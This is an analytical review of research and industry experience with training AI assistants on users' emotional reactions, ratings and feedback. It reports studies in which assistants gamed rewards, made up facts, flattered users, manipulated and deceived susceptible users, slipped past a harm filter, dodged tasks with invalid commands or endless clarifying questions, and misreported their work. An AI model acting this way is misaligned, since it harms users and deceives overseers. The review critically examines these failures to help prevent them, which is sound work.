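Suppose LUSTER writes four replies to a relaxed user and four to one who is already angry.

| User | Simulated reactions | Average | Standard deviation | Emotion advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | +1, 0, 0, −1 | 0 | 0.71 | +1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |
| Angry | 0, −1, −1, −1 | −0.75 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |

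A reply that leaves the relaxed user neutral receives no reward, while one that calms the angry user to neutral receives 1.73, so the reward does not encourage the assistant to avoid angry users. Scoring replies this way addresses the problem of establishing cause, which randomised trials solve for real students. The problem is easier here because a simulated user can receive four different replies at the same point in the conversation.

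The division by the standard deviation has a cost. If three reactions are neutral and the fourth is negative by pure chance, the unlucky reply gets −1.73, as large a penalty as it would get for a real mistake. (If all the reactions are the same, the researchers discard the set.)

A more serious problem is that the formula compares only feelings. Suppose no cheap hotel in town has parking. A reply that admits this might leave the user neutral, while one that invents such a hotel might satisfy them and so get the higher reward.

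Feng and colleagues found signs of this when they rewarded emotion but not task completion. They tested each version of two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, in 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment in the table is the average of the +1, 0 and −1 values.

| Training after imitation of human operators | Llama: tasks completed | Llama: sentiment | Phi: tasks completed | Phi: sentiment |
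|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 0.342 | 47.5% | 0.310 |
| Emotion reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 49.8% | 0.345 |
| Task reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 50.8% | 0.324 |
| Both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 51.2% | 0.316 |

With the emotion reward alone, the Llama version pleased simulated users more, but its task completion rate fell by 5.7 percentage points, more than four times the standard error. The share of facts that the system left out of its replies or made up also rose, from 1.50% to 2.19%. The Phi version completed slightly more tasks, so the harm isn't inevitable. The researchers suspect that different models exploit the reward in different ways.

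Combining the two rewards worked best, which the researchers take as a sign that the rewards complement each other. The evidence for this is thin. Adding the emotion reward to the task reward raised completion by 1.1 points for Llama and 0.4 for Phi, both less than one standard error. Most of the improvement in task completion came from the task reward. For Phi, adding the emotion reward also lowered sentiment slightly.

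This study also tested the system on live users, which few of the others did. Paid workers completed assigned tasks with LUSTER or with a version without emotion labels or reinforcement learning, then rated how they felt from 1 to 5.

| Version | Ratings | Users who said the system gave all the information | Users' own sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without emotion or reinforcement learning | 98 | 87.8% | 4.05 |
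| LUSTER | 99 | 90.9% | 4.22 |

The results favour LUSTER, but Feng and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the two versions, and the approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference in success is −6 to 12 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the emotion reward, because LUSTER had the task reward as well. LUSTER asked for clarification in 72.7% of conversations, compared with 53.1% for the simpler version, and ended warmly in 22.2%, compared with 10.2%. Asking what users need is a more useful way to please them than a warm goodbye, and it is encouraging that apologies rose only from 18.9% to 22.0%.

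The workers wrote much shorter messages than the simulated users. Emotion detectors do worst on short messages, so a reward learned from talkative simulated users may work less well on real users.

### Credit for single turns

A reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which reply helped. In *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user updates two scores from 0 to 100 after every reply, one for the strength of its negative emotion and one for its relationship with the assistant. The scenarios include comforting someone, building rapport, repairing trust after the assistant makes a mistake, and staying firm when a user applies pressure.

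Each scenario defines a realistic good ending and a bad one. Suppose a user whose request is refused starts with negative emotion at 75, and a good ending would be 30. If the conversation ends at 50, the assistant has covered 25 of the 45 points and scores 0.56 for emotion. The final score averages this with a relationship score calculated the same way. The assistant can get full marks without delighting the user, which is an improvement on a reward that always aims for 100. However, the formula has no separate term for whether the assistant maintained its refusal, so it relies on the simulated user not being pleased when the assistant gives in.

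For training, each turn also gets a process reward, which is the average of the fall in negative emotion and the improvement in the relationship, divided by 100. If the first reply lowers negative emotion by 10 and improves the relationship by 10, its process reward is 0.10. If the second reply makes both worse by 4, it gets −0.04. The researchers subtract the average reward, 0.03, from each and multiply by 15, which gives the first turn a bonus of 1.05 and the second a penalty of 1.05. These adjustments add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the conversation's total.

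Qwen3-8B scored −22.4 before training, on a scale from −100 to 100. It reached −4.9 with only the final reward and +22.4 with the turn-by-turn credit. Without subtracting the average, it reached +10.0.

The same step could cause problems in teaching. Suppose the assistant first tells a student that their answer is wrong, then explains why. The correction upsets the student a little and is penalized, while the explanation gets the bonus, even though it made sense only because of the correction. If the conversation as a whole wasn't much better than others in its group, training will make such corrections rarer. Ferreira and Lefèvre's formula would largely offset the correction's penalty once the student recovered. The adjustment in *EIBench* applies to each turn separately, so the student's recovery in the next turn doesn't reduce that penalty.

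### Keeping the words of the reaction

In *Listening to the Echo*, Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid reducing a user's reaction to a number. Their method, Reaction Aware Policy Optimization, first uses GPT-4o to find the turns that changed the user's emotional state in a set of support conversations. At each of these turns, the model in training writes several replies and a simulated user responds to each. A second model reads all the responses together, ranks the replies and writes a critique of each.

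The ranking works as an ordinary reward. To use the critique, the researchers show it to the model along with the reaction to the model's worst reply, and record how this changes the probability of each next word. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without seeing the feedback. In the case of the student with the number sequence, the model would learn from "its a differnt sequence" as well as from the low score.

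The idea addresses a weakness of emotion rewards, but its measured effect on emotion was very small. On a test where GPT-4o plays the user and rates mood improvement from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.21 before training and 1.26 after. A version that replaced the simulated reactions with a fixed list of expert criteria scored 1.28. The version trained with simulated reactions did score higher on the overall rating, which also covers qualities such as empathy and safety, with 2.27 against 2.18.

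People compared the two versions on 50 simulated support conversations. They preferred the one trained on reactions in 23, the one trained on expert criteria in 16, and neither in 11. If the versions were equally good, a split of 23 to 16 or wider would occur about a third of the time. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test how much their results depend on the choice of simulated user.

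### What "verifiable" means

Wang and colleagues call their emotion scores "verifiable", meaning that each score follows from explicit reasoning about the character's personality, history and goals, and that others can inspect this reasoning. Researchers usually apply the term to rewards for mathematics and programming. In mathematics, a program can compare an answer with the correct one, and anyone can check the result because the correct answer doesn't depend on the program. An emotion score has no such independent answer.

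With real users, a detector can infer an emotion from a message that the person doesn't feel. That mistake can't occur with a simulated user, which has no feelings apart from the ones the simulator writes down, so the score is correct about the character almost by definition. It is still uncertain whether real people would react as the character does, and a more consistent simulator doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

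Even the consistency of these results is limited. *RLVER* is based on SAGE, a benchmark of simulated support conversations. Zhu and colleagues report a SAGE score of 16.3 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.9 for a model of the same name. The two groups may have used different prompts or reasoning settings, but the difference is about three times the 12-point improvement that Zhu and colleagues' training produced on SAGE.

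Wang and colleagues support the score's validity by citing earlier evidence that it correlates strongly with a standard questionnaire on the quality of helping relationships and with ratings of empathy in single utterances. These correlations are useful, but they come from conversations with models not trained to raise the score, so they can't replace the coaching check from educational testing.

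Wei and colleagues come closest to that check. They ran RLVER's training method three times on Qwen3-8B and asked three people to rate conversations from 100 new scenarios on a scale from 0 to 4. The raters did not know which system had produced each conversation.

| Version of Qwen3-8B | SAGE score | EIBench score | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.9 | −22.4 | 2.3 |
| RLVER | 72.0 | −9.8 | 3.0 |
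| RLVER with more varied simulated users | 69.4 | −40.6 | 2.7 |
| Wei and colleagues' method | 79.2 | −7.6 | 3.5 |

The human ratings rose with the emotion score, and the raters agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78). So training on simulated emotion can produce conversations that people consider more supportive. This is the best evidence for the method. But the raters read conversations with simulated users, so the evaluation did not test whether the model comforts real people who are upset. Outside readers also often miss what the person in a conversation feels.

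The third row shows the risk of relying on one simulator. The researchers added users who differed in trust, emotional intensity and willingness to share details. The resulting assistant gained more than 15 points on SAGE but lost 18 on EIBench, so a developer who checked only SAGE would have seen a clear success. The best method in the table uses the same varied users but trains the assistant mostly with those it satisfies about half the time, which seems to prevent the loss.

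Stable training doesn't prove that a reward is valid either. *Echo-N1* (2025) compared two reward models trained on the same preferences about empathetic dialogue. Training was steady with the model that wrote out its judgement, but the model that output only a number led to severe reward hacking, in which the assistant raises its score by exploiting the reward model's faults. A steady rise in the score rules out some failures, but flattery could also produce it. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that their assistant didn't win by writing longer replies, which rules out only one possible shortcut.

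### Judges that resemble the simulator

In the main RLVER experiment, DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing. The test scenarios were new, but the simulated users reacted in the same way as in training, so the test did not show whether the trained model would do as well with users who react differently.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues made the simulated users stricter. The strict users revealed less about their wishes and responded well to 33% of support strategies, compared with 52% for the original users. The best assistant scored 79.2 with the original users and 59.6 with the strict ones. An assistant trained on the strict users scored only 44.7 with them, probably because a weak model seldom received enough positive feedback to learn from.

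Zhu and colleagues measured how much a judge favours itself. They tested 15 models on EIBench with two simulators, and had people talk to pairs of anonymous models and choose the better one.

| Model | Rank with Qwen3-Max as user | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as user | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8 | 10 | 2 |

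Each simulator ranked its own model eight places higher than the other simulator did. People ranked both models in the middle. Without these self-judgements, the simulators' rankings correlated at 0.93 with each other, and at 0.82 and 0.70 with people's. The simulators therefore agreed more with each other than with people, as the trained judges did in the AutoTutor study. Annotators especially liked phrases such as "let's figure this out together", which the simulators seem to have undervalued.

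A correlation of 0.82 is good for a benchmark that compares existing models, but it doesn't establish that a model trained to score well with the simulator will please people. The human comparison did not include the trained models. Scores from a second simulator provide partial evidence. Training raised the smaller model's score by 44.8 points with Qwen3-Max, which had played the users in training, and by 40.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so about 90% of the gain transferred. The larger Qwen3-32B gained 25.3 points with Qwen3-Max and 13.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so only about half transferred.

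The larger model scored higher than all 15 models in the comparison with the training simulator, but seven of them beat it with the other simulator, so some of what it had learned was evidently specific to Qwen3-Max. The smaller model's losses were largest in comforting and building rapport. They were smaller in repairing trust and holding firm, where success depends on more concrete behaviour such as admitting a mistake.

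Both trained models also improved on EQ-Bench 3, a test of social reasoning that has a different format and uses Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. The larger model's score rose from 74.3 to 84.5. This is decent evidence that the models learned more than how to score well with one simulator, though all the judges are language models and may share a bias toward warm, articulate replies.

### Results on other tasks

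Researchers commonly check whether emotion training damages a model's general abilities. The results are mostly reassuring.

| Test | Before | After emotion training |
|---|---|---|
| RLVER: mathematics (MATH500) | 77.8 | 76.6 |
| RLVER: programming (LiveCodeBench) | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| RLVER: following instructions (IFEval) | 70.4 | 68.6 |
| EIBench, 8B: competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 70.0 | 67.9 |
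| EIBench, 32B: competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 73.3 | 69.6 |
| EIBench, 32B: science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The 1.2-point drop on MATH500 amounts to six of its 500 problems, and the drops on AIME, which has 30 problems, amount to about one problem each. All the mathematics scores fell, so there may be a small real decline in mathematical ability, but it is hard to distinguish from chance.

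Training on simulated reactions may help with some social tasks beyond comforting people. Ye and colleagues tested their method on SOTOPIA, where two language models play characters who negotiate, cooperate or persuade each other. The training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score for reaching its character's goal from 7.91 to 8.41 out of 10, while the version trained on expert criteria scored 8.17. On the hardest scenarios, the version trained on reactions scored slightly lower than the one trained on criteria, at 7.19 versus 7.23.

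None of these tests covers the situation in which an emotion reward is most likely to do harm. The mathematics problems come from neutral test sets and involve no user who would be upset to hear they are wrong. LUSTER's users could be harmed by a false answer, and training on the emotion reward alone made the Llama version less truthful with them.

### Manipulation of susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, designed an experiment to look directly for harm. Language models played users who wanted therapy-like conversation, help with a booking, advice about a decision or answers to political questions. The reward was the simulated users' approval, similar to a thumbs up. An assistant can increase both approval and positive emotion by telling people what they want to hear, although the two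 are different.

The assistants reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. One encouraged a user recovering from methamphetamine addiction to take a small dose to get through the week. Assistants in the booking task learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users susceptible to manipulation. The assistant learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while it treated the other 98% properly. A developer might not notice this. If, hypothetically, manipulation raised a susceptible user's approval from 0.5 to 0.9, the average over all users would rise by only 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008. A reviewer who read 100 random conversations would find, on average, two with a susceptible user. Reinforcement learning can still find the gain because it compares possible answers to the same user, and the difference in approval is large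 for susceptible users.

The researchers tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process and having a second language model filter out harmful conversations before the assistant learned from them. Both remedies helped in some settings and backfired in others, where the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation that the filter missed. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language also did not reliably detect the problem.

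The susceptible users were fictional, and the researchers wrote them to respond well to manipulation, so the experiment can't estimate how many real people would react this way. It does show that a model trained on user approval will learn to find such users if they exist. An emotion reward would have the same weakness if some people feel better after bad advice, as at least some people with addictions do.

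A simulator can also penalise bad support. Wei and colleagues describe a conversation in which an artist complains about a partner who belittles her work. The RLVER assistant sides with her completely and calls the partner "a waste of you". The simulated user grows angrier, and her emotion score falls from 40 to 10. The reward for that conversation would have been low, so the simulator did its job, and yet the trained assistant still behaved this way. (The researchers chose this example to show the strengths of their own method, so it may not be typical.)

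### Warmth and factual errors

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested whether a warmer manner affects accuracy. They trained five language models of different sizes to imitate warmer versions of ordinary answers. They then asked the models questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories.

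The models trained to be warm made errors 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the originals. They were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially when the user's message expressed sadness. They did about as well as before on standard tests of general ability. Models trained the same way to be cold did not lose accuracy like this, so the warmth, not the additional training, was probably the cause.

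These models learned by imitation, without an emotion reward, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning. But the RLVER assistant changed in a similar direction. A language model rated it on a scale from −5 for solving problems to +5 for empathy, and its score moved from −4.5 to about +4. Wang and colleagues checked the trained model on mathematics, programming and following instructions, but Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models also passed standard tests of that kind. A developer could easily run the missing test by asking a model factual questions before and after emotion training, once in neutral wording and once from a user who is sad and mistaken.

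## Deployed assistants trained on user reactions

Experiments with simulated users don't show how real people will react to the trained assistant. Companies with popular products can observe this directly, and OpenAI, Meta, Chai Research and Cursor have described training on ratings, emoji, retries and edits from users. Developers can record these signals without an emotion detector, but they still have to guess why a user reacted that way, and training can exploit a wrong guess just as it can exploit a wrong inference about emotion. None of the four companies describes a reward computed from live users' inferred emotions, though Hume AI, which sells voice software, has advertised something close to one.

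### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, using training that included a reward based on these ratings. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt as a quick fix. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

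OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second report, on 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update combined several changes, including ones for memory, fresher data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user feedback probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

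Changes that are harmless individually can add up. Suppose, hypothetically, that the primary reward takes 1 point off a flattering answer, and three changes each add 0.4 points to it. With any one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.6 points below a plain one, but with all three it scores 0.2 points above, and training starts to favour flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report removing the changes one at a time, so it is hard to say how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

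The two reports also differ on how new the use of thumbs ratings in training was. The first describes it as a routine part of OpenAI's training, and the second as an additional reward introduced with this update. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings differently, for instance to choose training examples. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who understood the update's reward to be the first of its kind and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky.

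Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test with a small number of users. But OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among other measures, so they were a poor check on a reward based on those ratings. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well. OpenAI later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

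Afterwards, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but didn't explain how it would measure this. Neither report says that the company stopped using rewards based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

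### Hearts at Meta

An experiment with heart reactions by Han and colleagues at Meta is more informative, because they trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in the weight of the heart reward. They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with users returning. Among new users, a share of hearted messages 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% higher odds for the same difference in thumbs up.

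The researchers then randomly assigned users to one of the versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight of the heart reward | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase adds 28 per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score comes from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements. Its scale is arbitrary, so it is hard to know how much worse the answers became, but a 16% drop seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that training maintained helpfulness.

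The smaller gain in hearts is also uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the true interval is probably wider. The larger gain is much too big to be due to chance.

People often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The assistant, which was rewarded for hearts, therefore learned to say goodbye. When one user greeted it, it replied that it had been nice chatting. The version with the strongest heart reward sometimes said goodbye at every turn. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

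These goodbyes explain little of the gain. If messages containing "bye" still received hearts at twice the rate of other messages, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues attribute most of the effect to a more cheerful tone, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The heart predictor distinguished poorly between factual and false answers, so it could do little to stop a friendlier assistant from becoming less accurate, as models trained for warmth did in the laboratory. It also gave low scores to some proper refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward.

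One proposal is to reward heart reactions only when an answer already scores well on helpfulness. This could prevent unnecessary goodbyes without penalising those at the end of a conversation, but only if the helpfulness score is lower for the unnecessary ones alone.

### Longer chats at Chai Research

Chai Research runs an app in which people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Its early experiments show that results depend heavily on the choice of signal. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, trained reward models to predict whether a user would keep chatting or press a button for a different answer. In tests with live users, they had the chatbot generate four answers and showed the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n sampling, without retraining the chatbot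 itself.

In their longest test, they followed new users for 30 days and compared each reward model with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The uncertainty in the last column is about 4.5 points either way. Choosing answers that kept people talking produced the longest conversations, but fewer users came back than when the chatbot gave answers users didn't want to replace. In other tests, conversations became up to 70% longer. Irvine and colleagues wanted to build entertaining chatbots and treated engagement as the goal, so they didn't measure whether users were better off.

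Conversation length also depends on things other than the answers. When the researchers added one second of delay, conversations became 3% shorter, and two seconds made them 6% shorter. A developer who compared a slow, careful model with a fast one by conversation length would underrate the slow one.

Both companies had chosen their signal as a stand-in for user satisfaction, but training on the two signals would encourage opposite habits. For example, a friendly goodbye would have scored well with Meta's predictor but badly with one that predicts whether the user continues the conversation.

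### Complaints in public chat logs

Users' typed messages resemble an emotion detector's input more than hearts or retries do, and researchers outside the companies can study them in public collections of conversations. Most of these messages express no feeling about the answer. *WildReward* (2026) examined 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat and found that about 82% were neutral and 17% negative. *UXBench* (2026) searched 40,000 sessions with AI assistants and found 15,110 repeated or rephrased requests, 386 complaints or dismissals, and 65 presses of the dislike button. Its search for complaints began with fixed phrases and probably missed some, but repeated requests were still clearly much more common than objections, and people can repeat a request without being annoyed.

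Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, tried to turn such messages into training data. They read 223 conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of them positive. They then gave a language model, Mixtral, definitions of praise and four kinds of complaint. It marked 134 passages, of which 58 were correct. When they asked it instead to find passages that revealed the user's satisfaction and rate them from 1 to 5, it marked 693, none of which matched the passages the researchers had identified. Mixtral is weak by current standards, but it was evidently better at recognising what a user was doing than how satisfied they were.

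The researchers ran the first version on a million conversations and trained three small models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained models to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals had not been trained to chat, so training on almost any conversations would have helped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the largest model won 78% of comparisons after training on praised answers and 75% after training on random ones. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on the praise.

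Liu and colleagues compared several ways of using feedback. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new answers to users' requests, then trained smaller models to imitate those answers. The table gives the results for one of the smaller models, Vicuna-7B, trained on WildChat data. MT-Bench contains short questions written by researchers, while WildBench contains longer requests from real users.

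| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Encourage praised answers, discourage criticised ones | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Knowing only whether the user was pleased was nearly useless. Using the words of the complaint gave the best result on the short questions and the worst on the long ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's detailed requests already state what the user wants, while training on complaints teaches a model to look for unstated wishes.

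GPT-4 judged both benchmarks, and a later paper by Don-Yehiya and colleagues gives reasons to distrust such judges. The researchers put errors into good answers, so they knew what a revision had to repair. The larger of two models repaired 96% of the errors with simulated feedback and 86% without it. The smaller model repaired 78% with feedback and 43% without it. Human checkers agreed well with these verdicts (kappa 0.81), but not with the verdicts on real conversations. Yet when an AI judge compared the larger model's revisions, it chose the one made without feedback 38% of the time and the one made with feedback 27% of the time, with the rest tied. So feedback may have helped more than Liu and colleagues' scores suggest, although a poor judge doesn't explain why the same method did well on one benchmark and badly on the other.

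Even an accurate complaint may not apply to other conversations. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model decide whether each piece of feedback should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and it judged that only 48% should. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the assistant should change that recipe, but not the one it gives the next person. A reward based only on the user's annoyance would penalise the original recipe for everyone. *WildReward* also found users complaining when a model had correctly refused a sensitive request, the same problem that Meta had with hearts.

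### Dissatisfied follow-ups to coding assistants

Code is a more favourable case because users usually find out whether an answer worked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its Composer model on live users' responses. The company collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, converts the users' responses into rewards, updates the model, and tests it before release. In 2026, it could release a newly trained version every five hours.

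In an A/B test of a new version of Composer, users kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The drop in dissatisfied follow-ups is the closest thing to inferred emotion in Cursor's account, but it is a test result. Cursor doesn't say that dissatisfaction was part of the reward, or how it identified dissatisfied messages. The new version was also 10.3% faster, which could account for some of the drop.

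Two faults in the reward appeared during training. The first arose because Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer issued an invalid command to read a file or run a program. Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the model succeeds at a hard task one time in five. A real attempt then averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, while an invalid command scores 0, which is better. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began to count them as failures. A reward that penalized user frustration would have the same fault if the developer discarded conversations in which the user left without replying, because an answer bad enough to drive users away would escape the penalty.

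The other fault was that Composer avoided penalties for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of writing code. Clarifying questions are often a good sign, and LUSTER's users seemed to like them, but here the assistant could have kept asking without ever doing the work. Jackson and colleagues noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

They argue that reward hacking is harder with real users, because people trying to get something done are less likely than a benchmark to reward a poor response. That is plausible for code that has to run, but someone who asks whether their business plan is good and receives flattery may not find out for months that the plan is flawed.

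Cursor had used the method before on Tab, a model that suggests code as people type, with a reward based on clicks rather than inferred emotion. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. Cursor's figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

Dissatisfied messages contain some information about the quality of a coding assistant's work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) studied conversations in which an agent had misreported what it had done. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of 849 messages, compared with 18% in an equally large comparison sample. Excluding the messages in which users first challenged the false report lowered the 40% to 31%.

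The difference is real but too small to identify false reports. If 5% of the user messages an assistant received came from such conversations, a dissatisfied message would have about an 11% chance of coming from one. About half of the users' messages in these conversations were neutral, and a false report that nobody noticed would cause no dissatisfaction. The users' words were often more useful than their mood. One user wrote that a fix was "still failing in CI", the automated tests that run on new code, and offered to move the session to a Windows machine.

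### Logging frustration without training on it

Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, detects user frustration with a word list, which developers found in its leaked code. In *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users’ Vulgar Language*, Tangermann quotes Claude Code's creator, Boris Cherny, who confirmed that the company uses the list to help judge whether people are having a good experience and puts the results on a dashboard. Neither the leak nor Cherny's reply shows that Anthropic uses the list for training.

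The list is deliberately crude. The developer Alex Kim told Scientific American that matching words costs almost nothing, while running a language model on every message would be expensive. Such a list will miss most frustration, as the booking company's keyword list did. It can still help compare releases if each has a similar share of users prone to swearing. It would be much worse as a reward, because the assistant could score well by preventing swearing without reducing frustration.

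According to a developer whom Tangermann quotes, the software apparently also asked Anthropic's own employees to share a conversation when they seemed frustrated, much as they might file a bug report. Such a request can give the company an account of what went wrong, and it does little harm if the employee wasn't frustrated.

*TRACE* (2026) automates something similar for AI agents. It combines explicit signs of failure, such as a thumbs down or a failed database query, with implicit ones, such as repetition or frustrated language. Each sign gets a weight of 1, 0.8 or 0.5, which the system multiplies by its confidence that the sign is present. If the highest result is at least 0.7, the system investigates the cause of the failure. An implicit sign with a weight of 0.8 therefore needs a confidence of at least 0.875. Signs with a weight of 0.5 can never start an investigation, however many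 there are, because the system doesn't add the results together. The system uses frustration to select conversations for diagnosis, and then has to determine whether the agent was at fault.

### Hume AI and the voice

Hume AI has come closest to saying that it trains on live users' emotions. Its voice interface for other companies' applications, launched in a test version in 2024, responds to pitch and tone as well as words. An older Hume AI product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, says the interface learns from users' reactions by optimising for "happiness and satisfaction". Biometric Update's *Robots that know if we’re sad or happy are coming* reported the launch and quoted the company's complaint that other AI systems relied on superficial, error-prone human ratings. These marketing statements don't explain how the interface measures happiness or whether a user's reaction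 changes the model's weights.

Hume AI's more recent article, *Emotional Intelligence Is a Training-Time Property, Not a Prompt*, argues that instructions can't make a model detect hesitation or strain if its training taught it to ignore them. It proposes a reward built from many raters' labels of recorded speech. The raters judge whether a reply suited the moment and acknowledged what the user's voice expressed. The article doesn't describe learning from live users' reactions.

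Raters are observers, so their labels have the same weaknesses as the observers' labels in AutoTutor and Crystal Island. Hume AI partly avoids this problem by defining its target as what people perceive. If listeners agree that a reply sounds cold, the label is correct under that definition, whatever the caller felt. But a company that buys such a reward to make its callers happier needs evidence of how callers feel, and the article reports no experiment comparing raters' scores with callers' own accounts.

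Developers have good reason to keep the emotional reward separate from the reward for completing the task. A model shouldn't be able to make up for brushing aside an upset customer by finishing the booking, or make up for a failed booking by sounding warm. If a developer adds the two scores together, a high score on one can offset a low score on the other. To prevent that, the developer would have to require a minimum on each.

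Hume AI now also sells emotion inference as a measurement tool. *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* advertises a Hume AI model that answers questions about a recording, such as "What emotion is the customer exhibiting?"

### The EU AI Act

European law restricts some of these uses. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces and voices. The text of the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines limit the ban to systems that use such data.

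Text alone therefore falls outside the ban. A school may use a detector that infers frustration from the words "doesnt work, its a differnt sequence", but not one that infers it from the student's face, voice or typing rhythm. Under the guidelines, the setting also matters. A language-learning app may infer emotions from the voices of people who use it at home for themselves, but not if a school requires its students to use it. A call centre may analyse its customers' voices for anger, but not its employees'.

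Where the ban doesn't apply, biometric emotion recognition is generally a high-risk use, which brings duties such as risk management and human oversight. In July 2026, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act also requires companies that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it that it is in use.

A recital, one of the introductory passages that explain the law, gives the reasons for the ban. It says that expressions of emotion vary a great deal across cultures, situations and even within one person, and that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and doesn't generalise well. The recital also points to the unequal power of employers and employees, or schools and students. All of these concerns apply to text too. Detectors that read short messages are among the least accurate, and a student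 has no more power to refuse them than to refuse a camera. The limit to biometric data makes more sense as protection for the body and its involuntary signals than as a judgement about accuracy. (Other laws still apply to text. A named student's messages are personal data, for example, so EU data protection law governs their use.)

### People who know they are being scored

In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked 132 Australian university students about software that tracks their gaze or reads emotions from their faces. The students watched videos of mock-ups, some with sensing and some without. They valued help that came at the right moment but disliked the monitoring, and it made no difference whether the software tracked attention or emotion. They preferred hints from the software to a visit from the teacher, partly because a visit could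 embarrass them in front of others. When they ranked six ethical concerns, autonomy and privacy came first and the benefit to learning came last.

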